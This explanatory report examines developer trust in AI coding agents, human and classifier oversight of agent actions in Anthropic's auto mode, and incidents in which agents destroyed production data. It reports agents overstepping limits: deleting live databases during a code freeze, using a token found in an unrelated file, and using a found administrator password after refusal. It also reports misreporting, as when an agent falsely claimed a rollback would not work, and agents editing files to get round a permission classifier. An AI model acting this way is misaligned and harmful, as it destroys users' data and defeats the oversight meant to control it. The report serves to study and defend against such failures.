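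The other large survey comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build software. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. According to Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 4% trusted AI a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all, which leaves 46% who trusted it somewhat. Over 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive. A tool can save time even if its users have to correct it, if checking its work takes less time than doing the work themselves.

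### Organisations that use agents

The best available evidence about agents working unattended comes from a smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

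Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, says these results show that most organisations limit their agents' autonomy. However, the respondents were individuals, and several may have worked for the same company. Some may have been following a policy they considered too strict, and others may have been more cautious than their employers required. A survey of organisations would need to ask whoever sets the rules what an agent may do without approval, and on which systems.

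The survey includes some managers and executives. Among senior executives, 79% agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy, compared with 61% of full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and behind-the-scenes parts of software. Despite this concern, executives were more likely to use agents every day (50% versus 40%). The rounding of the percentages suggests that only about 30 executives answered, too few for a firm comparison.

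### Reasons for distrust

Developers name accuracy and security most often as obstacles to using agents. In the 2025 survey, 87% worried about the accuracy of agents and 81% about security and privacy. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the April 2026 survey, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. Agents may have improved or people may have got used to them, but the newer survey was also much smaller and may have attracted different people.

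A sandbox improves security more than accuracy, so if these survey answers reflect people's real concerns, sandboxing alone would do little to address the most common one, inaccuracy.

JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on a survey by a company that makes programming tools, also lists loss of control among developers' central concerns, along with code quality, reliability, security and their sense of professional competence. Even an agent with a perfect record might not remove the worry about competence, because an engineer could accept that the agent merges records well and still object to only reading its logs.

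In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), most American adults thought AI would put their personal information at risk. Gallup (2026) found that most Americans had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, and that this trust had declined. People who distrust the company that uses an AI may say they distrust AI, even if they have no doubts about the model. Better sandboxing would not reassure people who suspect that the company will sell their data.

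Accountability is harder to assess because surveys do not always offer it as an answer. The April survey covered cost, company policy, security, accuracy, the effort of integrating agents, and their effect on the quality of work, but it had no item about who would answer for a mistake. Respondents may care a great deal about this, but the survey did not measure it.

None of these surveys reports a question about whether isolation or certification would make people more willing to let an agent work alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* comes closest, since most of the practitioners it surveyed said safeguards made them more likely to grant permission. Being able to check AI's work might also help. Nearly half of the developers in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey trusted AI when they could easily verify its output, and 93% considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. In the Quinnipiac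 poll, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% thought businesses were not open enough about using it. More regulation and openness might not make these people trust AI more, however.

### How wording changes the results

A month before the Quinnipiac poll, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58% trusted it not much or not at all. Quinnipiac's figure for trust was 21%. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen 14 percentage points in a month, and Quinnipiac's own figure had hardly changed in nearly a year. YouGov asked how much people trusted AI, while Quinnipiac asked how often they could trust its information. Someone who thinks AI is right two times in three could answer "a fair amount" to YouGov and "only some of the time" to Quinnipiac. The pollsters also drew different samples, which may explain some of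 the gap.

Results can also change with how researchers group the answers. In TechTarget's (2025) comparison of DORA's results, the share of professionals who trusted AI somewhat or more apparently fell from 87.9% in 2024 to 70% in 2025, but the share who trusted it a little or not at all also fell, from 39.2% to 30%. The two figures for 2024 add up to 127%, so some people, most likely those who answered "a little", must be in both groups. If so, the 2025 figure that also includes those who answered "a little" is 93%, and trust rose.

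The choice of whom to survey can create a false trend. Before 2026, Pew asked about using chatbots only if people had heard at least a little about them, and it has since changed the question. Our World in Data warns that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Enthusiasts or people with complaints may be overrepresented, and a larger sample would not correct for this.

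Frequent users report more trust. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) notes that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience may have reassured them, but people who already trusted AI would also have been more likely to use it every day. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly give some of them access to separate these explanations.

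People may not act on the conditions they state for trusting AI. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Exceeds AI's *AI Developer Sentiment 2026* (2026) reports that 96% of them did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project's shared history. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from drawing attention to this gap. Some developers may also have good reasons to skip a check, such as when the code is for a prototype nobody will use. But a developer who tells a survey "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" may still stop verifying it after seeing many correct results.

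## How well people supervise agents

Users can approve a permission prompt without reading it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before most commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier allows or blocks the riskier actions, so the user rarely has to approve anything. Anthropic defended the change with an experiment on how well people had been deciding which actions to allow.

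### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company, worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its actions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

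People blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, but 76 points more than a person alone.

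People added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They blocked 14.6% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

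The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes such declines to approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop paying close attention. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, and the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

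### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and was about to change the product's default setting. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the basic conclusion easy to believe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

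The testers did not own the code and had nothing to lose if it broke. An engineer who would have to restore a customer database has a much better reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than people usually are.

The study also tested only one kind of supervision. Each person saw one dangerous command among routine ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would judge a plan or notice something strange in a log. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this study. That number matters because someone who refused every request would catch every dangerous command but prevent the agent from doing any work.

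An independent comparison suggests people catch far more threats when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two threats in three, nearly five times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. In real work, dangerous commands are rare, and users have little reason to expect one.

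The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They refused 45% of the time when an agent tried to delete a folder of build output, a routine step before rebuilding a program. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

The game also shows that attention is not enough when a command's text reveals little about what it does. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk. They missed "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. That command runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under "analyze", which in the game sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt, but most players approved the command anyway. In real work, a user might have to open several files to find out what such a command would do. An engineer who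 approves a command to run the database merge has the same problem, because everything that matters is in the file of merge instructions.

### How the classifier works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the classifier doesn't check actions that only read or search files. It also doesn't check edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can usually review and undo them with a tool such as Git. It checks all other actions, including most operating system commands and requests to websites.

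It works in two stages. First, a model quickly decides whether to allow an action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If the model flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

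To see why Anthropic accepted this tradeoff, suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and that an arbitrary ten of them are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss about one dangerous one, while the full system would block about 40 and miss about two. As long as dangerous actions are rare, most of what users notice will be false alarms, and people who are interrupted constantly may switch the system off.

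The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample is only 52 actions. By a standard statistical method, the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Qu and colleagues found that coding agents made similar mistakes about users' consent.

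Anthropic deliberately gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve a command, and hostile instructions in a web page or file cannot reach it directly. However, the classifier may lack facts it needs. In the overnight job, it might receive a command to merge two customer records without the records themselves, so it could not detect that the two women named Maria Lopez have different birth dates.

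When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or exits if it is running without a user interface. This is a sensible precaution against an agent that keeps trying to get around a restriction, but at two in the morning it could leave the merge half finished unless the company had grouped the changes into a transaction.

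### Ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently on a harder problem. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear, but the exact targets, the number of things affected or the level of risk was not. The tasks were cleaning up branches (separate lines of work on the same code), cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. They then judged each of the 253 actions that the agent took to change something.

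Claude Code's auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that auto mode blocked 27 of these actions and let 115 through. An AI model made the initial judgements about what was authorised, and people verified them.

Many of the misses never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent often edited the project's files directly to get the same effect, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. Of the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. These percentages imply that the classifier allowed 64 of the 115 misses, while the other 51 were file edits it never received, which a better classifier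 would not have caught either.

The miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, for requests that concerned a single object, and fell to 77.6% for the broadest requests. Auto mode might therefore be more likely to stop an agent from deleting a whole table of customers than from deleting the wrong customer's record.

Ji and colleagues consider their results compatible with Anthropic's published figure of 17% because the workloads were so different. The published tests of auto mode vary widely in what the classifier had to detect.

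| Test | What auto mode had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11.0% of 1,053 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real actions that went beyond employees' requests | 17% of 52 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% of 142 |

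Which figure applies to a company depends on how clearly it writes its instructions. An instruction such as "Clean up the customer table" would put auto mode in conditions close to those Ji and colleagues tested, while a list of the records to merge would make an unauthorised action much easier to recognise. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond one product. It tested coding agents on vague instructions for 69 families of operations tasks, each based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. Different agents, running on different models, overstepped their limits.

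Nobody has reported how well people would do on the same ambiguous tasks. Users have one clear advantage over any classifier, which is that they know what they meant by the request. The user who asked for "old branches" to be deleted knows whether that included a colleague's. Knowing this helped little in the August experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, and it is no help if the user doesn't read the prompt.

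Since these tests, Anthropic has also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to improve auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether its code is public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement was not limited to examples Anthropic had seen. The miss rate on ambiguous requests may have fallen too, but those are misunderstandings, so better detection of attacks may not help with them.

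Results were better still for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode made little difference, however, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Willison remained doubtful. He did not see how any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch necessary files with a tool that actually steals data, because the command would look like a normal part of setting up the software.

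### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Actions the user had not explicitly requested caused harm rated 7 or higher in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

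This comparison has an advantage over the experiment, because these people were doing their own work and had something to lose. But they also chose how to supervise the agent. If people kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even with good supervision.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions Anthropic's systems flagged. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 381 sessions in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the amount of harm was the same. These counts are invented, and Anthropic does not give the real ones. A company would learn more from the number of harmful sessions per thousand sessions in each mode, preferably after randomly assigning similar jobs to the two modes.

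In Anthropic's own use of auto mode, the classifier has blocked some serious mistakes. In one case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic selected these cases as successes, so they don't show how often auto mode prevents such mistakes.

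### How supervision changes with experience

Before auto mode existed, Claude Code users could choose to let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. New users have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens.

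Only some interruptions are safety checks. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, people supplied missing technical information or corrected something, which could prevent harm. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, people already had enough help to continue by themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

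Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be there. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could easily watch it. But the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who starts a turn that long may well go and do something else. The experienced users' way of supervising would not work at all for the overnight job.

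Anthropic also studied companies that build their own agents on its models. Claude classified 73% of the agents' actions as having some human involvement and only 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One would expect the reverse if people supervised most closely where the agent was most likely to fail. Anthropic's explanation is partly that approving each step gets harder as a task has more of them.

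Even people who want to supervise agents struggle with the amount of output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only interactive agents. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now build tools to monitor agents instead of reading everything.

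### Trust, fatigue or convenience

According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from about 93% in the March article, and start 25% of interactive sessions with prompts switched off. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The evidence for inattention comes from the experiment, in which people approved commands they should have refused. A high approval rate alone does not show inattention, because a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of an agent's requests if 97% of them were reasonable.

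Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual actions. People may pay more attention to plans, which describe the work in ordinary language and appear less often. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different method, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

Even people who discuss choices with an agent may leave the decision to it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 experienced analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of a coding agent. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour for each of several decisions. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers asked for their reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and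 only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Agreeing was not a mistake, since both options were defensible, but a company that asks an engineer for a second opinion on an agent's plan may often get a repeat of the agent's opinion.

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign that users accumulate trust. It also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been more willing to let the agent run alone from the start. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day.

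Convenience probably explains much of why people let agents act without asking. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely. About half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. An engineer with a deadline might write such a rule without becoming more confident in the agent.

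These motives would lead to different behaviour after an agent makes a visible mistake. People who came to trust the agent because of good results should go back to approving actions for a while, and experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that they might overreact. People who switched off approval prompts to save time might change little, especially if someone else had to repair the damage. Usage records could show whether people keep prompts on for production systems and switch them off for test copies. If they do, their choices would reflect a judgement about risk as well as impatience.

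### Sandboxes and the number of prompts

Anthropic introduced sandboxing to Claude Code in October 2025, partly to reduce approval fatigue. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two boundaries, which limit the files the agent can change and the servers it can contact. Within them, the agent can run commands without asking each time, and users receive a prompt if it tries to reach something outside. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%.

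A reduction of that size would turn 50 prompts into eight. If people's attention depends only on how many prompts they have already seen, their catch rate would stay closer to the 17% of fresh testers than to the 5% of tired ones. They might catch more if prompts appeared only when the agent reached a boundary, since those are more worth reading than prompts about routine commands. But nobody has tested this, and 17% would be a poor catch rate for a production system. The sandbox helps more by limiting the damage when the user approves something without reading it. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into such limits than into supervising what agents do, because any method that judges actions will sometimes miss a harmful one.

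Claude Code asks fewer questions inside the sandbox whatever the user thinks, so the fall in prompts does not show that sandboxing makes people trust agents more. Sessions that start with prompts switched off would be better evidence. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends this setting only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Users who follow that advice are relying on the isolation, while those who use the setting on an ordinary laptop are either relying on the agent or not thinking much about the risk. Anthropic's figures do not show how many sessions fall into each group.

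### Reviewing changes to production systems

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its March article, the company also warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure, and that switching to it could be a step backwards for someone who really does check every action.

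This advice is compatible with the finding that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, because the testers were working through a long series of prompts on code that meant nothing to them. An engineer reading one set of changes to a familiar database would probably do better. But none of these studies measured how much better, so the advice rests on the reasonable assumption that careful reviewers catch more.

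An engineer could review the agent's list of proposed merges for the overnight job, and the script to carry them out, the previous afternoon. Claude Code has a setting that refuses any action needing approval unless someone has approved it in advance, so the company could permit that one script and little else. The agent must not be able to edit the script after the engineer has approved it. Otherwise the company would have the same problem as with "npm run analyze", where new instructions can run under a familiar name.

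The company could also measure how well its engineer reviews the list, much as Anthropic measured its testers. Suppose a colleague secretly adds ten merges known to be wrong, and the engineer finds eight of them along with 12 real mistakes. The engineer catches about 80% of mistakes, so the list probably contained about 15 real ones (12 divided by 0.8), and about three are still there. This estimate is reliable only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The colleague also has to remove all the planted mistakes before the agent starts work.

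## Incidents in which agents damaged live systems

Agents have deleted live databases and other production systems. Three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 are among the best documented, although much of the evidence comes from the people who lost data and the companies whose products were involved.

In two of the cases, part of the account comes from an explanation the agent wrote at its user's request. These explanations are weak evidence because a language model writes them the way it writes any other text. They can read like sincere confessions and still be wrong about why the agent acted. Logs of the agent's commands are better evidence, but they record only what it did.

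### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app and the database both ran on Replit, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days.

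Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. But Replit did not automatically separate the development and live databases at the time, and the agent could still write to the live one and deleted its data. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion affected records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, but Tom's Hardware traces the exact counts to the agent's own message. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of how insurers might assess such losses, reports that the agent apparently also created about 4,000 fake user records. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. The only evidence for that explanation is the agent's own statement, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

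The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, say the platform's rollback restored it. If Lemkin had believed the agent and stopped trying to recover the data, the loss could have been permanent.

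Masad offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollbacks, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to NDTV (2025), Lemkin had written "I will never trust @Replit again". Within days, he told Fortune that apps built this way would eventually be ready for many commercial uses, but were "not quite there today". The agent had no new record of good work by then, so his softer tone probably came more from the recovery and the promised changes.

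### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account and Amazon's reply.

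The AWS interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, and those engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person. Amazon replied that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that its AI tool Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon also said in a published statement that the interruption affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries.

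Neither account explains what problem the engineers wanted to fix, exactly what Kiro deleted or how AWS restored the service. AWS wrote an internal postmortem but did not publish it. Afterwards, it introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, though The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer.

Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, in which another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had contributed to a production outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the failure affected only an internal system.

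### PocketOS and the misplaced token

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes an incident there in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent's login details didn't match, so it searched elsewhere and found an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database.

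The token gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent used it to send one command, which deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database, along with the backups on the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

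The deleted data was eventually recovered, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which confirms the token and the command, and says that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site.

The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. It wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and Crane treated this message as a confession. The explanation is plausible, but it is no more reliable than the Replit agent's claim to have panicked.

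Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour period in which customers could undo a volume deletion made through its website. Deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. After another customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window did not apply to the API. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the delay to API deletions, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each token can do.

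### What would have limited the losses

Replit's agent and Kiro used access that people had given them, and the PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file. None of these accounts describes an agent breaking out of a sandbox. A sandbox might have helped PocketOS by hiding that file or blocking connections to Railway. It would have helped less in the other two cases unless it also removed the agent's access to production.

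The table estimates what four other measures would have done.

| Measure | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | Prevented the loss, if the agent could not write to the live database | Prevented it, if the role could not delete the environment | Prevented it, if the token could only manage domains |
| A second approver | Prevented it, if the database enforced the approval and the approver read the command | Probably prevented it, because deleting a whole environment is conspicuous | Prevented it, if Railway required the approval |
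| Delayed deletion | Made recovery easier, if the delay covered database records | Given engineers time to cancel | Reduced months of missing data to a short interruption |
| Separate backups | Provided another way to recover | Helped little, because the reported loss was time | Limited the loss to changes since the last backup |

Narrower credentials look like the best prevention in all three cases, but PocketOS may not have been able to get them. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one project or environment. But Crane needed to limit which actions a token could perform. Even with Railway's limits, a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

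Requiring a second approver works only if the agent cannot run the command without approval. The PocketOS agent sent its command directly to Railway, so a rule in the agent's instructions could not stop it. The approver must also pay attention, which people often fail to do when asked to approve many commands.

Delayed deletion would have protected PocketOS well, but it covers only some kinds of damage. If an agent in the overnight job merged two customers' records by mistake, it would edit the database without deleting the disk, so a rule like Railway's would not apply.

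Kaya and colleagues tested some of these measures. They first ran scripted mistakes, without an AI model, on four common types of database. Minimum backups, set up from the vendors' documentation, recovered all the protected rows. They then gave small AI models database tasks that made damage easy to cause. Least-privilege accounts eliminated the loss of original data on two systems but made almost no difference on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, because they still allowed agents to delete individual records. On those four, a third to just over half of the loss came from agents following a deletion instruction hidden in the data.

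The experiment also reproduced something like the PocketOS case. The researchers left an administrator's password in a database table. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents read the password and used it, mostly after the database had refused a command. The rate was low partly because agents rarely came across the password. The model Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20. More capable models might behave differently, but restricting an agent's own account is not enough if the agent can find someone else's password.

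### Similar mistakes by people

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair a standby copy of its database. The engineer meant to erase the files on the standby server but erased those on the main one. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted.

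GitLab was supposed to have several ways to recover lost data. The daily backups had been failing because they used the wrong version of a program, and the mail server had rejected the emails meant to warn staff. Staff had not enabled another type of backup on the database servers because they assumed the others were sufficient. GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer had copied the database about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, along with 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

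If the PocketOS agent's explanation was right, it made much the same mistake as GitLab's engineer, confusing one system with another. Unlike the agent, the engineer noticed and stopped. Abdelwahab argues that people who realise they have made a mistake ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. That is an opinion from a company whose customer had just lost data to an agent. At GitLab, neither stopping quickly nor asking for help could bring back the 300 gigabytes. GitLab concluded that it should focus on making recovery easier rather than on stopping engineers from running particular commands.

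Four weeks later, an Amazon employee caused a much larger outage while following an established procedure to remove a few servers from S3, Amazon's storage service. The employee entered one value incorrectly and removed too many. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, S3 took more than four hours to return to normal, and other services that depended on it also failed. The employee had permission to run the command, so restricting who could run it would not have prevented the outage. AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave too few running.

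### How people divide the blame

After a person caused the 2017 outage by typing the wrong value, AWS concluded that the tool had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". By contrast, Amazon attributed the interruption in the Kiro incident to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The first statement explained a major outage to customers, while the second disputed a newspaper article. Still, Amazon added safeguards in both cases, which makes sense only if it thought another person could make the same mistake.

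The two accounts of the Kiro incident could both be accurate, because deleting the environment required both the permissions and a decision, by Kiro or a person, to use them that way. Amazon argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action, and it is true that any tool or person with those permissions could have deleted the environment. But an ordinary script deletes what its author told it to delete, whereas Kiro, if the Financial Times's sources are right, chose deletion as the solution.

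One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. This puts some of the responsibility on whoever allowed agents to work that way. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. Its anonymous critics may have motives too, such as disliking tools they are under pressure to use.

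A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said only one incident involved AI, and that its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to spread further than it should have.

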